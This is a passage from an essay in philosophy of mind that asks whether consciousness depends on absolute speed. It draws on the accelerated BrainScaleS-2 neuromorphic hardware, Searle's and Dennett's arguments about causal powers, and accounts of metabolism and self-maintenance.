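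The factor of 1,000 comes from differences in capacitance and conductance, which set the membrane's time constant, $C/g$. In round numbers, a cell might have a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens, which gives a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A chip with 2 picofarads and 0.2 microsiemens has a time constant of 10 microseconds, which is 1,000 times shorter because the capacitance is 50 times smaller and the conductance 20 times larger. These figures are realistic. The model cells in *A mean-field approach to the dynamics of networks of complex neurons* have 150 picofarads and 10 nanosiemens, and *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) gives about 2.47 picofarads as the largest capacitance available in BrainScaleS-2's neuron circuits.

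The chip is fast because its capacitors are small and its currents are comparatively large, as *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* explains. Nothing about this resembles rescaled physics, since the chip works near room temperature, its electrons have their ordinary mass, and its voltages stay around a volt. The designers also had a practical reason to prefer high speeds because, according to *Event-Based Vision at the Edge*, running the first BrainScaleS system at an accelerated pace allowed smaller capacitances. Like yeast, silicon circuits of this design have a range of speeds that suits them.

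That range has a lower end. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes BrainScaleS-2's speed as adjustable and uses the customary factor of 1,000. Billaudelle and colleagues measured membrane time constants of up to about 915 microseconds and adaptation time constants ($\tau_w$) of up to about 853 microseconds. The cells in *A mean-field approach* have a membrane time constant of 15 milliseconds, so their membranes could run as little as 16 times faster than biology. But their adaptation time constant is 500 milliseconds, so the circuit must run adaptation at least 586 times faster than biology. To keep the ratio between the two time constants right, the whole cell has to run about 590 times faster. Slowing the circuit to the brain's own pace, to test whether its speed is what disqualifies it, would require different components.

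Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, note that analog neurons cannot be sped up, slowed down or halted as easily as digital ones. The charge on a capacitor keeps leaking while an experimenter waits.

### What the chip keeps and what it leaves out

Rescaling the brain's physics would keep every internal ratio the same. On the chip, the membrane and synaptic time constants keep their ratios only after engineers have adjusted each circuit, because no two transistors are identical, so neuron circuits with the same settings behave differently. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) report in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* that calibration brought time constants to within 5% of their targets in a 32-neuron prototype of BrainScaleS-2. That error is smaller than the 18% shift that a fever causes in the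 ratio between gating and diffusion rates, so anyone who thinks experience depends on such ratios can hardly object to it.

The calibrated circuits also fire in patterns like those of neurons. Billaudelle and colleagues gave 128 of them a constant current and tuned them to produce patterns known from models of biological cells, such as regular bursts or a single spike followed by silence. All 128 produced the patterns, with slight deviations in the timing and number of spikes. In *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) used the older wafer to run a synchronous firing chain, a network in which each group of neurons sets off the next. They describe it as the largest spiking network that anyone had run with analog components and individual synapses.

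Noise is harder to match. Wunderlich and colleagues list thermal noise, interference between neighbouring wires and slight instability in the stored settings, and show that the same input produces different spikes on different trials. The brain's randomness comes from other sources, including the random opening of ion channels. The chip's noise need not have the strength that the $\sqrt{\lambda}$ rule requires.

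Delays between chips stay the same however fast the neurons run. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, connected several chips and found that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one to another. With an acceleration factor of 1,000, this corresponds to about a millisecond of biological time, well below a typical membrane time constant. At 10,000, it would correspond to 9 to 13 milliseconds, comparable with the membrane time constant. Ilmberger and Schmemel suggest lowering the acceleration factor for networks in which the delay causes trouble. A rescaled brain could not have this problem, because its delays would shrink along with everything else.

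Part of this delay comes from electronics that engineers could improve, but they can't improve on the speed of light. Light takes a microsecond to cover 300 metres, which is a millisecond of biological time at a factor of 1,000. A copy of a human brain made from current parts would be far larger than that. Ilmberger and Schemmel expect a rack of 120 chips to hold about 61,000 neurons, so the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would need 1.4 million racks. (They attribute the low density mostly to past design choices and reused components, so a purpose-built machine could be much smaller.)

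The hardware is also partly digital. Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, explain that a spike leaves its neuron as a digital message carrying an address, timed by a clock that ticks every 8 nanoseconds. Two digital processors on the chip handle slower biological processes, including changes in synaptic strength. Someone who thinks consciousness needs continuous time, as Buonomano does, could accept the neurons' voltages and still object to the digital messages between them. The imaginary circuit avoids this objection only if its connections are analog too.

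The table groups the main biological processes by how BrainScaleS-2 handles them. "Preserved" means that the chip has the same feature at a thousand times the speed, within the errors just described. "Modelled" means that the chip uses something simpler in its place, and "left out" means that the chip has no counterpart.

| Process in a brain | On the chip | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane time constant | A capacitor and an adjustable leak | Preserved |
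| Synaptic time constant | Synaptic current decays at a set rate | Preserved |
| Order of spikes | Same order, apart from noise and fixed delays | Preserved |
| Adaptation | A second voltage stands in for slow channels | Modelled |
| Plasticity (learning at synapses) | Analog sensors record spike timing; digital processors change the weights | Modelled |
| Ion flow through channels | Electrons move through transistors; no pores open | Left out |
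| Diffusing messengers | Spikes travel as digital messages; a number can stand in for dopamine | Left out |
| Ion pumps | A power supply drives the circuits; no ion gradients need restoring | Left out |
| Self-repair | Software can recalibrate a circuit but cannot rebuild it | Left out |

The last four rows include the processes whose speeds set the limits on a living brain. The chip can fire a thousand times as often without any pumps, for example, because it has no concentration gradients to maintain. It has escaped the limit by leaving out the process that imposes it, which rescaled physics would not do. (Whether any of these omissions matters to experience is a question for later.)

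### Accelerating the environment

A circuit that runs a thousand times too fast for an ordinary room can interact with an environment that also runs fast. Engineers at Heidelberg have built several closed loops of this kind, in which the chip's output changes its surroundings and the surroundings supply its next input.

Wunderlich and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Pong. The playing field has a row of columns. When the ball is in a given column, the matching input unit sends a train of 20 spikes, 10 microseconds apart, to 32 neurons. The neuron that fires most decides which column the paddle heads for, and the network receives a reward that depends on how close this is to the ball. After each attempt, every synapse changes its strength $w_{ij}$ by

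$$\Delta w_{ij} = \beta\,(R-b)\,e_{ij}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ the average reward so far, $\beta$ the learning rate and $e_{ij}$ a record of how closely the neuron's spikes followed the input's. Synapses that contributed to a better result than usual grow stronger. Random variation in the neurons' firing helps, since it makes the network try different moves.

The network learned to keep the paddle roughly under the ball. This took seconds, corresponding to hours of biological time, and the whole chip used 57 milliwatts. An equivalent software simulation was at least ten times slower and used about a thousand times as much energy. The chip's own digital processor ran the game, so the ball moved at a speed that suited the neurons.

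In a second experiment, the chip steered a virtual bee. Bees can fly out on a winding search for food and then head straight home, which requires keeping a running total of distance and direction. The chip ran a scaled-down version of a network model based on the anatomy of the bee's brain. Sensory neurons received the bee's heading and the apparent motion of the scene past each eye. After a random outbound flight, two motor neurons took over the steering. Schreiber and colleagues report that the network reliably brought the bee back to its starting point. According to Pehle and colleagues, one round trip took 200 milliseconds, equivalent to 200 seconds for a real bee. They then improved the network by simulated evolution, testing 1,000 variants in each of 200 generations. This took about 12 hours and would have taken 448 days at a bee's pace.

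In both experiments, the neurons ran at the same speed relative to their surroundings as they would in life. Environment dependence is therefore a reason to exclude fast circuits only when their surroundings are slow. Neither experiment provides evidence about whether a circuit could be conscious, and a few dozen neurons playing Pong are not a plausible candidate for consciousness on any view discussed so far.

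Physical surroundings are harder to speed up. Schreiber and colleagues also built the PlayPen, a device in which two motorised arms move a light sensor across a screen. Pehle and colleagues describe a task in which the network had to find the brightest point, with three inputs from the sensor driving four motor neurons. The arms used voice coils, the actuators that position the heads in a hard drive, because these respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds. The network learned to follow the light, but the arms took at least about 10 milliseconds to swing back and forth, equivalent to 10 seconds for the neurons. Pehle and colleagues concede that the chip could only control this environment "in slow motion".

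Stradmann and Schemmel (2024), in *Closing the loop*, connected the chip to an electric motor that needs precisely timed currents in its coils. A sensor measured the motor's angle, and six neurons with membrane time constants of 20 microseconds controlled which coils were switched on. The neurons had been trained to imitate a conventional controller. A spike could travel out of the chip, through the interface and back in 1.2 microseconds, so communication was fast enough even for these neurons, but the motor was too slow. At its nominal 205 revolutions per minute, one turn takes about 0.3 seconds, or nearly five minutes of the neurons' equivalent biological time.

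The difficulty is inertia, because moving an arm the same distance in a thousandth of the time takes a million times the acceleration. Rescaled physics would provide that acceleration, since forces would be a thousand times stronger and masses a thousand times smaller. Engineers have to work with ordinary masses, and the PlayPen's designers could only make the moving parts as light as possible. The virtual bee has no mass to move, so its world could run as fast as its neurons.

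## Do the brain's causal powers, in Searle's sense, include its speed?

Placing a fast circuit in a fast environment removes one objection to it, but the circuit still has no ion channels, neurotransmitters or pumps. The philosopher John Searle would ask whether it has the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain's workings is sufficient to produce consciousness. He never says explicitly whether speed is one of them, so the evidence comes from his remarks about neurons, his comparisons with other organs and his long dispute with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks speed matters a great deal.

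### What another machine would need

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts from the claims that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, and that running a computer program is never enough by itself. To support the second claim, he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. He is running a program for Chinese but understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program would understand none either.

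Searle concludes that any other mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which he calls a trivial consequence. The mechanism has to match only the brain's power to produce a mind. It could presumably do without others, such as the power to warm the scalp. Searle (1982), in *The Myth of the Computer*, accordingly allows that the machine "might use a different chemistry". He adds that nobody could rule out in advance that the electrical properties of a PDP-10, a computer of the time, reproduce some of the relevant powers. Murphy (2018), in *Searle on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quotes Searle as saying that whether silicon chips or even beer cans could do what neurons do is "a factual question".

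Speed could be essential to the way brains produce consciousness without being essential to every way of producing it. Similarly, a sparrow has to flap its wings many times a second to stay in the air, but an airliner flies without flapping.

Nothing in the Chinese room argument singles out speed as what the room lacks. A program has no speed until a machine runs it, but it doesn't specify the machine's weight, temperature or colour either. According to the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), Searle was confident that his challenge would survive any advance in computer speed. So he denies that a program plus speed is sufficient for a mind, which leaves open whether speed is necessary.

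Understanding is also different from experience, and Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle later described his conclusion as one about consciousness, and that the 1980 argument does not directly support this. His remarks about how the brain causes consciousness are more useful here.

### "Variable rates of neuron firings"

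One of those remarks seems to count speed among the brain's causal powers. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle writes that, as far as we know, "variable rates of neuron firings in different neuronal architectures" cause all the variety of our conscious life. He says the nervous system converts every stimulus into such rates, which then cause everything from the smell of a flower to the sound of a symphony.

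Searle's sentence is compatible with ratio dependence and doesn't commit him to absolute-rate dependence, even though a firing rate is a number of impulses per second. He is explaining variety, and differences between the rates explain it. Suppose that a flower's scent raises one neuron's rate from 10 to 40 impulses per second while its neighbour stays at 20. In a copy of the brain that runs a thousand times faster, the first neuron goes from 10,000 to 40,000 while the neighbour stays at 20,000. The first still starts at half its neighbour's rate and ends at double, because multiplying every rate by a thousand leaves the ratios between neurons, and between one neuron's rates at different times, unchanged.

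Searle's sentence doesn't establish ratio dependence either. Variable pitches cause all the variety of melodies, and a pianist who moves a tune up an octave, doubling every frequency, still plays the same tune. But multiplying the frequencies by a thousand would take concert A from 440 to 440,000 vibrations per second, far above the range of human hearing. Differences in pitch explain why tunes differ, but not which pitches people can hear. Similarly, differences in firing rate might explain why one experience differs from another, while some absolute range of rates determines whether there is any experience. The evidence behind the sentence can't settle this, because it comes from comparing neurons, or moments, in brains that all run at roughly the same pace.

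Searle also calls the claim tentative, like any causal hypothesis, and says that the functional unit might turn out to be a column or a whole array of neurons. If so, the rate of any single neuron may matter less than he suggests.

Searle's remarks on the unity of consciousness come closer to the subject of time. He says that when he speaks a sentence, he has to keep some memory of its beginning to know what he is saying by the end. This requires the memory to outlast the sentence. If the memory lasts ten seconds and the sentence five, speeding up both a thousandfold leaves the memory twice as long as the sentence. If only the brain speeds up, the memory is gone in ten milliseconds, before a mouth moving at normal speed has finished the first syllable. So the example supports a requirement that the brain's pace match the body's, but not that either run at a particular speed.

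### Digestion, lactation and thirst

Searle often compares mental phenomena with digestion, lactation and photosynthesis. Near the end of the 1980 article, he writes that intentionality is as likely as lactation to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins". He thinks expecting a simulated brain to produce a mind is as strange as expecting a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

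These comparisons fit process dependence best. A python may take a week to digest a meal and a hummingbird less than an hour to digest a stomachful of nectar, but biologists call both processes digestion. A simulation of the python's stomach would digest nothing, however fast it ran. When speed does matter to digestion, it matters relative to the rate of another process. For example, a python that gets too cold may regurgitate its prey because the carcass is rotting faster than the snake can break it down.

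The comparisons leave open how narrowly to define the process. A glass vessel of acid and enzymes can do much of digestion if the word means breaking food down into molecules an animal can absorb, but it only imitates digestion if the word means what a living gut does. A biological naturalist who relies on the analogy has to make the same choice for consciousness, and under a broad enough definition a circuit of transistors might count as conscious.

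Thirst is the one mental state for which Searle sketches a mechanism. Renin from the kidneys leads to the formation of the hormone angiotensin, which reaches the hypothalamus and sets off a series of neuron firings. As far as we know, he says, these firings are a very large part of the cause of thirst. He then imagines a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills, in which one can bangs into another for every neuron that fires, until a can pops up with the words "I am thirsty" on it. He takes it as obvious that the cans are not thirsty.

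The cans reproduce the order of the firings, so Searle must reject order dependence as the whole truth about experience. He does not complain that windmills are slow. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that he gives the same verdict on a man opening and closing the valves of water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons. (It also points out that the verdict now rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, since the man's own ignorance of Chinese no longer does the work.)

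An accelerated analog circuit is an intermediate case between the water pipes and the brain. It isn't a program, so the argument about programs does not apply to it, and Searle treats silicon as an open question. But he does not say what silicon might share with neurons that water pipes could not. One could fill this gap with a particular mechanism, as Ned Block does with electrochemical signalling, but Searle leaves the question to neurobiology.

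### Dennett on fast thinking

Dennett agrees that the brain's causal powers matter and disagrees about which ones. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, distinguishes two propositions that he thinks Searle's supporters confuse:

- Proposition S, Searle's: no computer program by itself could produce what a human brain produces, namely mental phenomena with intentional content.
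- Proposition D, Dennett's: nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being.

Dennett considers S incoherent. He is not convinced that D is true, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet against it. D could be true even if the right program, running fast enough, would be a mind, because living tissue might be the only thing that can run it fast enough.

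Dennett begins his case with *Flatland*, a Victorian novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic once objected that no such being could exist, because in two dimensions you cannot connect even five things to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights, and that mathematicians have shown how to build a universal computer in two dimensions. But this takes more time, and he argues that in practice a brain needs three dimensions because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it quickly enough to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is.

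The same reasoning counts against computers that do one thing at a time. They can in principle compute whatever a parallel machine can, but they take too long over tasks such as recognising patterns and searching memory. So a machine that matches human performance probably needs massively parallel hardware. It might still be electronic, and Dennett asks whether electronics could keep up. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day. (A single graphics processor can now do around 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per second, so this comparison no longer counts against electronics.)

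Dennett's most speculative step is to suppose that a neuron's response to its inputs depends on information processing by enzymes and other large molecules inside it, so that each neuron is a tiny computer. A microchip imitating the neuron would have to model those molecules with much larger components. Electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses, but the chip might still take too long to work out when the neuron should fire. Dennett takes the idea from the biologist Jacques Monod, who wrote of the "cybernetic" power available to a cell with hundreds or thousands of such molecules.

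The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that neurons could not exploit this power. A nerve impulse is vastly larger than a change in one molecule, and the slow diffusion and amplification needed to turn the molecular change into an impulse would use up all the time the molecules had saved. If an enzyme finished its work in a microsecond, the result would take about 50 milliseconds, or 50,000 times as long, to diffuse across a cell body. Diffusing a tenth of a micrometre to a nearby channel would take only 5 microseconds, so Llinás's objection is much stronger against computation that involves the whole cell than against computation right beside a channel. Even there, the result would need amplifying, and the channel would usually take about a millisecond to respond. Other neuroscientists were less sure than Llinás that diffusion is the only means of communication inside a cell, but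 they had no alternative to offer. Dennett concludes that this line of argument is "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

Even if the speculation were correct, biology would matter only for its speed relative to events in the outside world. Dennett says that in a universe where the events that matter unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He then imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. A thought that takes the fast machine one second takes the slow one about eleven and a half days. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the world, so we might call it "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is. Dennett denies that speed above some critical level creates a "mysterious emergent effect". Slowing down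 the outside world, if that made sense, would work just as well as speeding up the machine.

This applies environment dependence to having a mind, and it sets a minimum speed but no maximum. An accelerated circuit easily meets that minimum, and any trouble it had in an ordinary room would come from the mismatch between its speed and that of its surroundings.

Environment dependence is awkward as an account of experience, because slowing the world around the beer-can machine would turn it into a mind without changing anything inside it, and speeding the world up again would turn it back. That is tolerable if "mind" means something that can cope with its surroundings, but it is much harder to believe that someone's pain would stop because events outside had sped up. People also have vivid experiences while dreaming, when they are not steering a body through anything. Dennett does not dispute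 this in this chapter, which is about intelligence and explicitly puts off a full discussion of consciousness. His remark that some patients with Parkinson's disease may have brains that are "terribly slowed down but otherwise normal" does not suggest that those patients feel less.

### Two locomotives

Searle had already conceded much of what Dennett says about speed, though he didn't think it helped Dennett's case. In a June 1982 letter about *The Myth of the Computer*, Dennett used "control powers" to mean a running program's ability to direct something in the real world, such as an oil refinery or a human body. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a silicon chip, or a beer-can contraption "suitably sped up and hooked up", could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain. Dennett asked what other causal powers such a device could lack, if they made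 no difference to anything the body said or did.

In his published reply, Searle accepted that a robot run by beer cans could in principle match human behaviour exactly and still have no mental states. He compared the case to that of a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance "on quite different internal principles". The engines differ in how they work inside, which is where Searle looks for the causal powers that produce minds. The analogy is limited, because a train's speed is not the speed of its pistons, and Searle does not discuss how fast the internal parts of a mind must move. But it shows that he would reject a beer-can machine that kept pace with a human, so slowness cannot be his reason for rejecting the cans.

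*Fast Thinking* quotes later correspondence in which Searle says that control powers "by themselves are irrelevant". He distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to turn inputs into outputs, and says that a successful robot might be a "total zombie", with no inner life. Searle and Dennett returned to the subject in The New York Review of Books in December 1995, when Searle reread Dennett's chapter and answered it without mentioning speed. He complained that Dennett had misrepresented the Chinese room, an argument about meaning, as one about consciousness, and had assumed that whatever behaves as if it had a mind must have one.

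Dennett's strongest complaint against Searle is about evidence. Searle says that whether silicon can produce a mind is an empirical question, yet he also says that if silicon perfectly mimicked a brain in real time, an observer would have no reason to think it produced a mind. Dennett asks how Searle then knows that left-handed people have minds, since their brains might only mimic the control powers of brains that produce minds. The complaint also applies to absolute-rate dependence, as the half-speed room showed. If experience needs a particular pace in seconds, one could equally ask whether people with slightly slow nerve cells are conscious.

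Searle's answer starts from the fact that each of us knows we are conscious. Neuroscientists can find out which processes in our brains are responsible, then look for the same powers elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to distinguish neurons from beer cans, but it is less useful for speed. Researchers would always find the responsible process in brains running at the brain's pace, and would still have to work out whether that pace was part of the cause.

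### Hofstadter's speed knob

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that the slowness of the Chinese room misleads people about whether it understands. In 1981 he and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I*, with a commentary by Hofstadter. In it he treats the Chinese room as one setting of a machine for generating thought experiments. The machine has five knobs, which control the material of the simulation, its level of detail, its size, the "demon" who carries it out and the demon's speed.

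| Knob | Chinese room | Haugeland's demon | Earth-sized brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons | Firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Demon | Human-sized | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Trillionths of a second between synapses | A reasonable pace for a human |

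Hofstadter defends what Searle calls the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and still understand no Chinese. Hofstadter thinks that readers side with Searle partly because the man is our size and works at about our speed, while a simulated Chinese speaker whose answers come "at the rate of one per century (with luck)" is hard to identify with.

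The philosopher John Haugeland proposed the case in the middle column. A woman's neurons can no longer pass transmitter to one another, but a tiny demon darts between her synapses and stimulates each receiving cell exactly when the transmitter would have arrived. Searle says that she obviously still understands Chinese, provided that the demon has fully restored her brain's powers. So he accepts replacing one of the brain's chemical processes with something that works quite differently and much faster, as long as her own neurons keep firing at their normal times.

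Hofstadter then enlarges her brain to the size of the Earth, gives the job to a human-sized demon working at human speed, and asks why Searle, if he listened to the woman before, should not listen now. But size and speed are harder to change than this suggests. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires once a second and has a thousand synapses, the demon must make about 10¹⁴ deliveries for each second of her mental life. At one delivery a second, that would take almost three million years. Each input to a neuron would still drain away within tens of milliseconds, because enlarging a cell increases its membrane's capacitance and leak alike and so does not lengthen the membrane's time constant. Searle could reply, with good reason, that this demon has not restored her brain's powers.

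If Hofstadter slows the membranes, the channels and everything else to match the demon, the result is rescaled physics with $\lambda$ of about 10⁻¹⁴. Whether the woman still understands depends on whether her brain keeps its causal powers when everything slows equally, and neither Searle's answer to Haugeland nor Hofstadter's challenge settles that. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin considered the same problem of time scale and concluded that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

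### Can a causal power depend on seconds?

Some causal powers do depend on a rate in seconds, and an argument against Searle gives an example. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a parody of the Chinese room by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that the magnet does produce waves, but at a frequency far too low for anyone to see, and that Searle has likewise slowed understanding down until people no longer recognise it.

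Pinker means this as a defence of slow minds, but the physics of light also shows how speed could make a real difference. Ultraviolet light causes sunburn and red light does not, even when the red light is much brighter, because the energy of a photon is

$$E = hf$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ is Planck's constant. A photon with too low a frequency has too little energy to cause the damage. Here a causal power depends on cycles per second, and a fixed constant of nature explains why. A defender of absolute-rate dependence could hope that firing neurons have a power of the same general kind, which appears only within a certain range of rates.

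The energy $hf$ can't be the effect that makes experience depend on speed. For a neuron firing 40 times a second, $hf$ is over a hundred billion times smaller than the thermal energy of a single molecule in the brain, and if the neuron fired a thousand times faster, $hf$ would still be over a hundred million times smaller. The defender would need to find some other physical effect that depends on the number of firings per second, and then explain why experience depends on that effect. Searle proposes no such effect, and Dennett explicitly denies that speed alone has causal powers of this kind.

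If Searle rejected the accelerated circuit, he could argue from his writings that transistors do not do whatever neurons do to produce consciousness. He would have no basis in those writings for arguing that the transistors should be slowed down. But he could not yet say what the transistors fail to do, since by his own account it may take a revolution in neurobiology to find out how firing neurons cause experience.

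## Does metabolism tie experience to a particular pace?

Searle leaves neurobiologists to find out what neurons do that transistors do not. One proposal is that neurons keep themselves alive. A living cell falls apart unless it keeps repairing and replacing its own parts, and several philosophers and biologists think that minds arise from this constant upkeep. If they are right, experience may require the upkeep to happen at a certain speed.

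### From staying alive to having a point of view

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the case in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Petrol passes through a car engine and leaves the engine as it was, but an animal's food becomes part of the animal. Over the years the animal replaces much of the matter in its body, so it is not identical with any particular batch of matter, yet it dies if the exchange stops. "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", Jonas writes, in a line Seth uses as an epigraph. Jonas concludes that a living thing has something at stake. Warmth or food can be good for it because they help it to continue, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone. He takes a living thing's concern for its own continuation to be the beginning of an inner life.

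The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more formal account of self-renewal, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating its own components and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. Cells are the standard example. Seth points out that a car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and not itself.

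The definition contains no rates. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated it with a computer simulation in which particles move on a grid. A catalyst turns some of them into links, the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. Whether the chain survives depends on how fast links form compared with how fast they decay, not on how many seconds the computer takes over each step.

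The philosopher Evan Thompson drew on both accounts in *Mind in Life* (2007). His best-known example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for something that needs it, so the bacterium's needs give its surroundings a meaning, and Thompson sees this as the simplest form of what minds do. According to this thesis, known as life-mind continuity, a mind's organisation is a richer version of that of any living thing. Thompson did not conclude in the book that bacteria have experiences, because he thought that consciousness probably also needs a nervous system.

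Biopsychism holds that all living things feel, whereas Seth's version of biological naturalism holds that only living things feel. Neither claim implies the other, and Seth accepts only the second. He compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, a reply to Seth, thinks this position is unstable. The more closely Seth ties consciousness to processes that go on in every cell, the harder it becomes to say why yeast is not conscious. If he answers that consciousness also needs a brain that models the world, the modelling alone may account for consciousness.

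If all living things feel, as biopsychism holds, it would be very hard to argue that experience requires a narrow range of metabolic rates. Well-fed gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while some microbes buried deep under the sea floor may take centuries to renew their material. If both feel, experience is compatible with metabolic rates that differ by a factor of millions. Someone who thinks pace matters is better off claiming that only some living things feel and that those happen to share a range of speeds.

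### Production and decay

A simple model shows what self-maintenance requires. Let $P$ be the number of copies of some protein in a cell. The cell makes $s$ new copies per second and loses a fraction $k$ of its existing copies per second:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = s - kP$$

The number stops changing when production equals loss, at $P = s/k$. Multiplying both rates by $\lambda$ leaves the steady number at $\lambda s/(\lambda k) = s/k$. The only change is that the cell recovers from a disturbance $\lambda$ times faster, because its time constant falls from $1/k$ to $1/(\lambda k)$.

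Suppose a neuron needs a million copies of a protein and half of them break down in a week. (Half-lives of several days are typical for brain proteins, although some last far longer.) To replace them, the neuron has to make 1.15 copies per second.

| Case | Copies made per second | Half-life | Steady number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neuron | 1.15 | 7 days | 1,000,000 |
| Both rates 1,000 times faster | 1,150 | 10 minutes | 1,000,000 |
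| Only decay 1,000 times faster | 1.15 | 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| Only production halved | 0.57 | 7 days | 500,000 |

Self-maintenance therefore fixes a ratio. The neuron in the second row keeps itself going as successfully as the one in the first.

The surroundings can still set a limit. Heat, radiation and corrosive chemicals break proteins down at a rate that the cell does not choose. Suppose that they fix $k$, and let the cell also dismantle a fraction $d$ of its proteins per second on purpose, as real cells do. To hold the number at a target $P^*$, it needs

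$$s = (k+d)\,P^*$$

Since $d$ cannot be negative, production cannot fall below $kP^*$. The cell can renew itself at any rate from that minimum up to the limit set by its energy supply, provided that it dismantles the surplus. A harsher environment raises the minimum, but no environment determines a single correct pace.

The model also gives Jonas's idea of having something at stake a time limit. If production stops, a cell that starts with $P_0$ copies and needs at least $P_{\min}$ has

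$$t = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{P_0}{P_{\min}}$$

seconds to put things right. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production is not enough for things to matter to an organism. It must also notice when it is drifting towards its limits and do something about it. Whether it acts in time depends on its speed of response relative to $k$. An organism that decays a thousand times faster has a thousandth of the time, and if it also responds a thousand times faster it is in no more danger than before.

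Protein renewal is very slow compared with experience. In the second it takes to hear a short phrase, the neuron in the table replaces about one protein in a million. Energy supply matters on a timescale much closer to that of experience. In a 1943 experiment, volunteers lost consciousness about seven seconds after an inflatable neck cuff cut off the blood to their brains. This is good evidence that human consciousness needs a continuing supply of oxygen and fuel. But the delay depends on how quickly the brain uses up its energy, so we could expect a brain that used and received energy at half the rate to last about fourteen seconds.

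### Algorithms, living systems and time

Seth connects life with time more directly than Jonas did. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay he wrote after his 2025 article, repeats the point that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, even with "a microsecond or a million years" between them. The timing of steps does matter in a brain, because the second law of thermodynamics always applies and cells decay if they pause their repairs. Seth adds that experience itself seems to flow rather than jump from one state to the next. An account that mentions only the order of states would therefore leave out something essential to both the brain and the experience.

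All of this could be true without experience needing any particular speed. If Seth's argument works, it refutes order dependence but leaves ratio, environment and process dependence open, and it would take a further argument to establish absolute-rate dependence. A waltz, for example, can be slow or fast, but a dancer who gets the steps in the right order and holds each for a random length of time is not waltzing, because the steps are out of proportion. Seth appeals to the need to outrun decay, which supports dependence on the ratio between repair and decay.

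The need to renew what decays does not sharply separate brains from computers either. Seth himself says, "Computation exists out of time, but computers do not." The main memory of an ordinary computer stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to read and rewrite every bit, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. This matches the production and decay model, since renewal has a minimum rate and only the electronics limit how fast it can be. The computer differs from a cell in that it renews the charge but not the capacitor.

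Some critics doubt even this difference will hold up. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. The claim about desktop computers seems too strong, since they cannot make a replacement for a single transistor, but it is easy to imagine a robot that made and fitted its own parts. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

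Some living things can also be paused. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, sometimes for decades, and some of these embryos later develop into healthy children. A warm cell has to keep replacing what it loses because warmth keeps the decay going, but at −196 °C an embryo makes and loses almost nothing. In the model, $\lambda$ falls almost to zero and $P$ stays the same. An early embryo is presumably not conscious, so this is no evidence that experience would survive such a pause. But it does show that a living system can stop without dying when its decay stops too.

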